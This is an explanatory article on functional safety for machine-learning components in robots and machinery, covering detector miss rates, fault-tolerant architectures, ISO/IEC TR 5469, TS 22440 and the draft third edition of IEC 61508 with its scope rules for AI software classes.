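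The test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, many of them deliberately difficult. The detector missed 1,897 of the people, or about 25%. Kurzidem and colleagues calculated that nine consecutive frames would be enough, because the chance of missing a person in all nine is 0.25⁹, or about four in a million. They state that this holds only if the frames are statistically independent.

The frames almost certainly aren't independent. Two of the reported failures are a person bending to tie a shoe and a person whose features are mostly hidden behind a box. If the detector misses someone in either situation in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, and an ordinary video camera records nine frames in well under a second.

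The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a target per hour. The team would need to know how often people approach the arm to convert one into the other. Even with perfect independence, three approaches an hour would give about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which exceeds the target. The project is useful as a worked method and a record of what detectors miss, but it does not establish the failure rate.

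*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats the conversion more carefully, using an example from aviation. Pai starts with the safety target for the aircraft system and derives requirements for a network that detects "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows missed signs to cause 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. The detector has twelve images in which to find each sign, and a separate rule sets how many detections confirm it.

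That rule strongly affects how good the network must be. If the images were independent, the network could miss almost half of them and still meet the halved target when a single detection was enough, but only about 12% when the rule required six. The warehouse robot's team faces the same choice. A robot that stops on a single frame will miss fewer people but make more unnecessary stops. The team also has to count encounters. If the robot meets someone in its path twice an hour, a target of one failure in a million hours allows one miss in two million encounters.

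### Three architectures and how they fail

Testing can hardly support such a claim for a network on its own. TR 5469 therefore prefers an architecture that tolerates failures over relying only on improving the AI, and Clause 10.2 describes three ways to build such an architecture.

A monitor checks for signs that the network is unreliable and, if it finds any, switches to a conventional back-up that takes a simple action such as braking. The monitor can check whether the camera images resemble the training data, whether the depth estimates are physically plausible, or whether activity inside the network is unusual.

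This fails if the monitor misses a problem. Simple limits on the input, such as a minimum brightness, are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. A monitor that is itself a neural network may have the same gaps. The switch can also come too late for a heavily loaded robot to stop, so the monitor has to act early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

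The back-up action may be dangerous too. TR 5469 gives power-off as an example of a failsafe action, which works for a wheeled robot whose brakes engage when power is lost. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that a walking robot without power falls over. The team, at Siemens, put a humanoid behind a light curtain and a safety controller. Established methods can give failure rates for those two parts, but not for the robot's balance controller, which has to bring it to a standing halt. The team therefore does not claim SIL 3 for the complete stop.

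**A supervisor that limits outputs.** A conventional speed limiter could keep the warehouse robot always slow enough to stop within the distance its cameras cover. More advanced versions use control theory to keep a machine inside a set of states from which it cannot reach a dangerous one. The guarantee depends on the assumptions about the machine being correct, and an oily floor can make the real braking distance longer than the calculated one. A limiter also cannot correct a depth image in which a worker is missing, so it would reduce the speed of a collision with that worker but not its likelihood.

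Adding a slow-down zone does not solve the problem of missed detections if both zones depend on the same network. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory workstation where a network estimates how much of each zone is occupied. The robot stops if occupancy exceeds 0.1% in the inner zone and slows to 70% of normal speed if it exceeds 0.1% in the outer zone alone. The monitor intervened repeatedly as workers loaded and unloaded materials. But if the network fails to register a worker's arm, the robot may neither slow down nor stop. The developers call the system a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

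**Redundant, diverse networks** process the same scene, and the system combines their outputs, for example by stopping if any of them reports an obstacle. If two networks each miss one worker in a thousand and their errors are independent, both miss the same worker once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of each network's misses involve the same hard cases, both miss the same worker about once in ten thousand encounters, so adding the second network reduces misses by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

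TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors to reduce shared errors. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure, but a simulation can only include causes that somebody thought to model. Different sensors probably help most on the warehouse robot, because low sun through a loading door can blind every camera at once, even if the team trained the networks very differently.

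Adding a method that doesn't use machine learning can also provide diversity. Kurzidem and colleagues supplement their detectors with conventional motion detection, which can pick up a person in an unusual pose but is less useful when someone keeps still. Motion detection also responds to passing vehicles, so the arm would either stop for them, which the AI was supposed to prevent, or depend on the learned detector again to tell a vehicle from a person.

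## Which integrity levels AI may serve, and what the third edition of IEC 61508 changes

TR 5469 does not link its technology classes or usage levels to SILs. For example, it does not reserve SIL 3 for Class I or limit a Class II network at level A1 to SIL 1. The only general statement on the matter is in Clause 11 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, that the level of safety a system needs is "independent of whether AI technology is used or not". If the press needs a SIL 3 stop with a light curtain, it still needs one with a camera and a neural network, because the hazard is still a hand under the ram. A team whose network falls short therefore cannot lower the target. The clause does not settle whether any network can reach it.

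The second edition of IEC 61508 has an entry on AI fault correction that advises against the technique from SIL 2 upwards. TR 5469 could have used this as an upper limit on the integrity levels AI may serve, but it did not, and its drafting group tied IEC's review of the entry to the group's own work.

### Annex C's low, middle and high requirements

Annex C is the part of TR 5469 that comes closest to grading AI by how much depends on it. It lists methods for low, middle and high requirements, with each grade adding methods to the one below. Most of the material is rearranged from a single earlier publication.

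| Requirements | Robustness of the model | Coverage of risks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Regularisation, cross-validation, randomised training, trying different model sizes | Some examples of each major risk factor and of serious combinations |
| Middle | Also adversarial training, smoothing, and tests that generate or detect adversarial examples | In principle, every pair of relevant values together |
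| High | Also the maximum safe radius, and formally checked robust training and smoothing | A standard set for each risk, such as every pair or every triple |

The low-grade robustness methods are ordinary good practice in machine learning. Regularisation, for instance, discourages needlessly complicated models. In adversarial training, developers search for small changes to an image that make the detector miss a hand, then train the detector on the altered images. The maximum safe radius is the largest change to an image that is certain to leave the output the same.

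With smoothing, for example, that radius can be small. In a common version, developers add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each and take the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the majority answer with probability *p*, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

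That limit applies to the whole image and is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. The limit allows one of them to change by 0.58, or all of them by 0.0015 each, which is less than half a step on the usual 256-step scale. A torn glove changes the picture far more than that. So even the high-grade methods establish stability only around images the team already has, and a detector can pass them and still miss a hand in an unfamiliar glove. Annex C describes robustness as currently a difficult problem.

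The annex does not map its three grades to the four SILs. A team could reasonably treat SIL 3 as high and SIL 1 as low, but an assessor could reject that choice.

### The scope rule in Part 1

In their 2022 article for KAN, Steimers and Bömer wrote that the revision of IEC 61508 then under way made no provision for AI. That had changed by February 2025, when IEC circulated a draft of Part 1 for voting. Item o of the draft's scope applies the standard to "software technology class I", and to Class II together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. It does not mention Class III. The notes connect these classes with AI and refer readers to TR 5469.

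Item o contains no SIL limit, so a Class II hand detector could in principle serve a SIL 4 function if the team met all the requirements, and a Class I model gets no special treatment at any SIL. Item o does not mention usage levels either, so whether the standard applies depends only on the class.

This makes the classification matter much more than it did in TR 5469, where the scheme was only an example. Two assessors who disagree about whether the hand detector is Class II or Class III would now also disagree about whether IEC 61508 covers it. The standard does not mention Class III. It does not explicitly ban it, but most likely offers no route for it, which matches the TR 5469 table for levels A1 to C.

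A note to item o does allow SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. IEC kept the note in the version for public comment. The note makes sense because a processor has failure rates whatever program it runs. But it could mislead buyers, because a neural network could fail to detect one hand in four even when the chip maker has shown that the processor running it fails rarely enough for a SIL 3 function.

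According to another note in the draft, the standard can apply to part of a safety function but does not assign that part a final SIL. The supplier of a hand detector would therefore claim a systematic capability, such as SC 2, and leave the SIL to whoever assesses the complete stop function. IEC lists a clearer distinction between SIL and systematic capability among the main changes in the third edition.

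The draft is less clear about whether TS 22440 is binding. Item o refers to its "additional requirements", but the draft does not list it among the normative references, the documents a user must apply. The foreword also describes the new material on AI, human factors and security as requirements limited to the hazard and risk analysis, plus references to external guidance. Under this wording, a team with a Class II component could hardly ignore TS 22440, but the draft does not yet fully define how the two documents relate.

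### Different wording in Part 3

Part 3, on software, has its own scope item on AI, item k. In IEC's text for public comment, the item appears to join two incomplete sentences. It applies to Class I, but the words after the semicolon, "software technology class II and III", have no verb and no condition about TS 22440.

Read literally, Part 3 covers all three classes. However, the second half may once have begun with "does not apply to" and lost those words in editing. Both readings conflict with Part 1, which allows Class II on a condition. Part 1 should probably prevail, because its general requirements apply to the whole series and Part 3 is to be used only with Part 1.

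The cross-references were unfinished too. Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 for the three class definitions, but Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In IEC's draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines a term about software tools, so Part 3 appears to have the right numbers.

Some form of the scope rule seems to have survived. IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 1 still lists a clarification of the scope on artificial intelligence, though it does not repeat item o. There is less evidence about row 5 of Table A.2. IEC describes the technique behind the row in Part 7, and Genorma's list of significant changes to that part does not mention the description. This suggests that IEC left the description unchanged and perhaps kept the row, but such lists can omit small changes. The row and item o could coexist, since the row concerns only fault correction.

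### Configuration data and development tools

Annex G of Part 3 covers products whose behaviour an engineer adjusts by entering values or writing a limited program. On the press, for example, a technician might set the smallest object the light curtain responds to. The annex isn't relevant to machine learning, although its title in the second edition refers to "data driven systems". IEC's 2025 draft renames these "systems configured by application data". The annex explains how to adapt the development process depending on whether the product's functions are fixed, limited or open, and whether the user configures or programs them.

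This annex does not suit a trained model, even though a network's weights are also data that determine behaviour. The technician chooses each setting for a reason and can check it against a specification, but nobody chooses the individual weights of a hand detector.

The draft's new Annex H matters more for AI. It sets requirements for confidence in off-line support tools, which developers use to build a safety system and which cannot directly influence it while it runs. Compilers and test programs are conventional examples, but coding assistants and the frameworks used to train neural networks also fit the description. The annex covers usage planning, classification of a tool in the context of its use, and user documentation. IEC also added a reference to these tools in Part 2, which covers hardware.

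Classifying AI tools by context works well because the same language model may be at level B1 in one project and B2 in another. The second edition already distinguishes tools whose output can enter the running program from tools that can only fail to reveal a fault.

New definitions in Part 4 distinguish direct from indirect verification of a tool's output. Direct verification depends on no other software tool. Indirect verification depends on another tool or takes place after integration. An engineer who reads C code from a coding assistant verifies it directly. Engineers can't verify the weights from a training framework by reading them, so they have to run the network and test it, which is indirect verification. Annex H may therefore be easier to satisfy for a coding assistant than for the tools used to make a hand detector.

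Part 3 also applies to software that developers use to build a safety-related system, so on a strict reading, a coding assistant based on a Class III model would fall outside the scope rule, much as it does in the TR 5469 table. Annex H would be a more sensible basis for judging it.

The railway sector is moving in a similar direction. The proposed amendment in *Railway Applications* covers AI as a development aid for tasks such as structuring requirements, prioritising test cases and drafting documents. It cites TR 5469 for context. In most of these uses, an engineer can correct the output before it affects a train.

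### The timetable, and a possible gap

IEC's votes on the drafts of Parts 1 and 4 closed on 9 May 2025, and the vote on Part 3 a week later. IEC registered the final text of Part 2 on 29 May 2026. The final votes on Parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's record for Part 1 lists the edition as still in development and gives no voting result or publication date.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The association is a British group that nominates members to the national committee on the standard. Its page is out of date in one respect, because it lists the draft for voting as due in early 2026, a year after IEC circulated it. Publication in early 2027 is still plausible after a November vote.

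TS 22440 is further behind. It began as a single project, which ISO and IEC closed on 6 May 2024. On the same day they registered Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance. Part 3 contains examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 according to ISO/IEC's project record, or 10 April according to the IEC record. A committee draft normally goes through at least one more vote. The Danish robotics association DIRA still called the specification "upcoming" when it announced a webinar on changes since 2025.

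The scope of TS 22440 names the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. According to DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 is for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* lists the same three uses for Part 2, which gives guidance instead of requirements. According to a BSI notice, the series applies to all types of AI unless stated otherwise and includes details specific to machine learning. None of these public scope statements includes a SIL limit, though the requirements themselves could.

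If the third edition is published before TS 22440, a Class II component will lack the complete route to compliance that a Class I component has. The team behind the hand detector could cite item o to show that IEC accepts Class II in principle, but it could not show that it had met unpublished requirements. If the assessor agreed, the team could work from a draft of TS 22440, accepting that the final text might differ. It could also continue to argue from TR 5469, as under the second edition. A strict assessor could decline to confirm compliance until TS 22440 was published.

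### Should AI have its own integrity limit?

Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, had already argued in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) for treating AI like any other control system. They note that a hazard analysis treats the controller as a black box, so the consequences of failure determine the SIL, regardless of what the controller contains. A nursing robot that carries patients would need a SIL, but an assistance system that a person can always override normally would not.

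Braband and Schäbe depart from IEC 61508 on how a team should show that it has reached the SIL. They regard a trained model as a statistical procedure that will sometimes be wrong, so they assign it part of the allowance for random dangerous failures instead of relying on prescribed techniques. The assessor must also see the model and check whether it suits the problem, whether the training data represent the conditions of use, and how large the errors are.

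They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by comparing a single measured value with a threshold. The values in each group follow a normal distribution. Suppose the press's detector worked this way, with a score for each approaching hand. If the detector may account for a tenth of the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and a hand enters the path of the ram ten times an hour, it may miss at most one hand in a billion. The threshold would then have to be about six standard deviations below the average score for a hand.

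The team has to estimate that average from a sample. With 100 independent images, the standard error is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the true average is lower than the estimate by that much, the miss rate nearly doubles. A larger sample reduces this error. The bigger difficulty is the assumption that scores are normally distributed, because they can follow a normal distribution closely near the average and still depart from it six standard deviations away, where the team has no data. Braband and Schäbe call their case an academic example for this reason, and warn that real projects would have to justify the assumption.

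A more basic objection is that a network usually gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its mistakes are not random in the way that relay failures are. The randomness comes from which images arrive, so a failure rate from one factory may be wrong for the next. Braband and Schäbe partly accept this, since they require similar operating environments and suggest safety rules that restrict where the system may run. TR 5469, which lists their paper in its bibliography, describes extending statistical assumptions from hardware to AI as a relatively novel approach. IEC's 2025 draft keeps the statement that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, so the third edition does not adopt the proposal.

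Braband and Schäbe report that in 2019 Putzer proposed a separate measure, λ_AI, which is similar to the hazard rate in functional safety. They object that it has no concise definition. Without one, an assessor could not tell how a given value relates to a SIL.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, gives a reason for caution about high SILs for deep networks. Engineers often call a system brittle if it works well within certain bounds and poorly outside them. Lohn argues that neither half of this description is certain for deep networks. If he is right, a team cannot earn a high SIL just by confining the network to familiar conditions, because it may not be reliable enough even there. That supports demanding better evidence, or an architecture that tolerates misses, more than it supports a fixed ceiling for every kind of AI, since a linear model with three verified parameters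 has little in common with an image network.

Steimers and Bömer, who write from an occupational safety perspective, complain that the classification ignores the risk from the whole system. A SIL limit for each class would have answered this complaint, but item o sets none. The SIL still applies to the complete safety function. Steimers and Bömer also expected the European Commission's AI regulation, first proposed in April 2021, to create a major need for supporting standards. The 61508 Association's overview of the revision takes no position on SIL limits for AI.

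Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, writes that a manufacturer who used AI in a safety function today would probably have to explain after an accident why it took that risk. One day it might instead have to explain why it left out AI that would have prevented the accident. He argues that even for risk reduction below SIL 1, which some think should not be regulated too strongly, people who put data into a system and are pleased when it behaves well should still have to manage their requirements and versions and prove that the concept works. He described this as the direction of the TS 22440 group as it met in Sydney in October 2025. The draft of IEC 61508 excludes any system that can make the risk tolerable by itself with an integrity below SIL 1, so any such rules for AI of that kind would have to come from elsewhere.

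A month after the Sydney meeting, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) presented an investigation of TR 5469 at a conference in Turin, titled *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*. The title is fair for a Class II network, because the requirements that item o depends on were still in draft.
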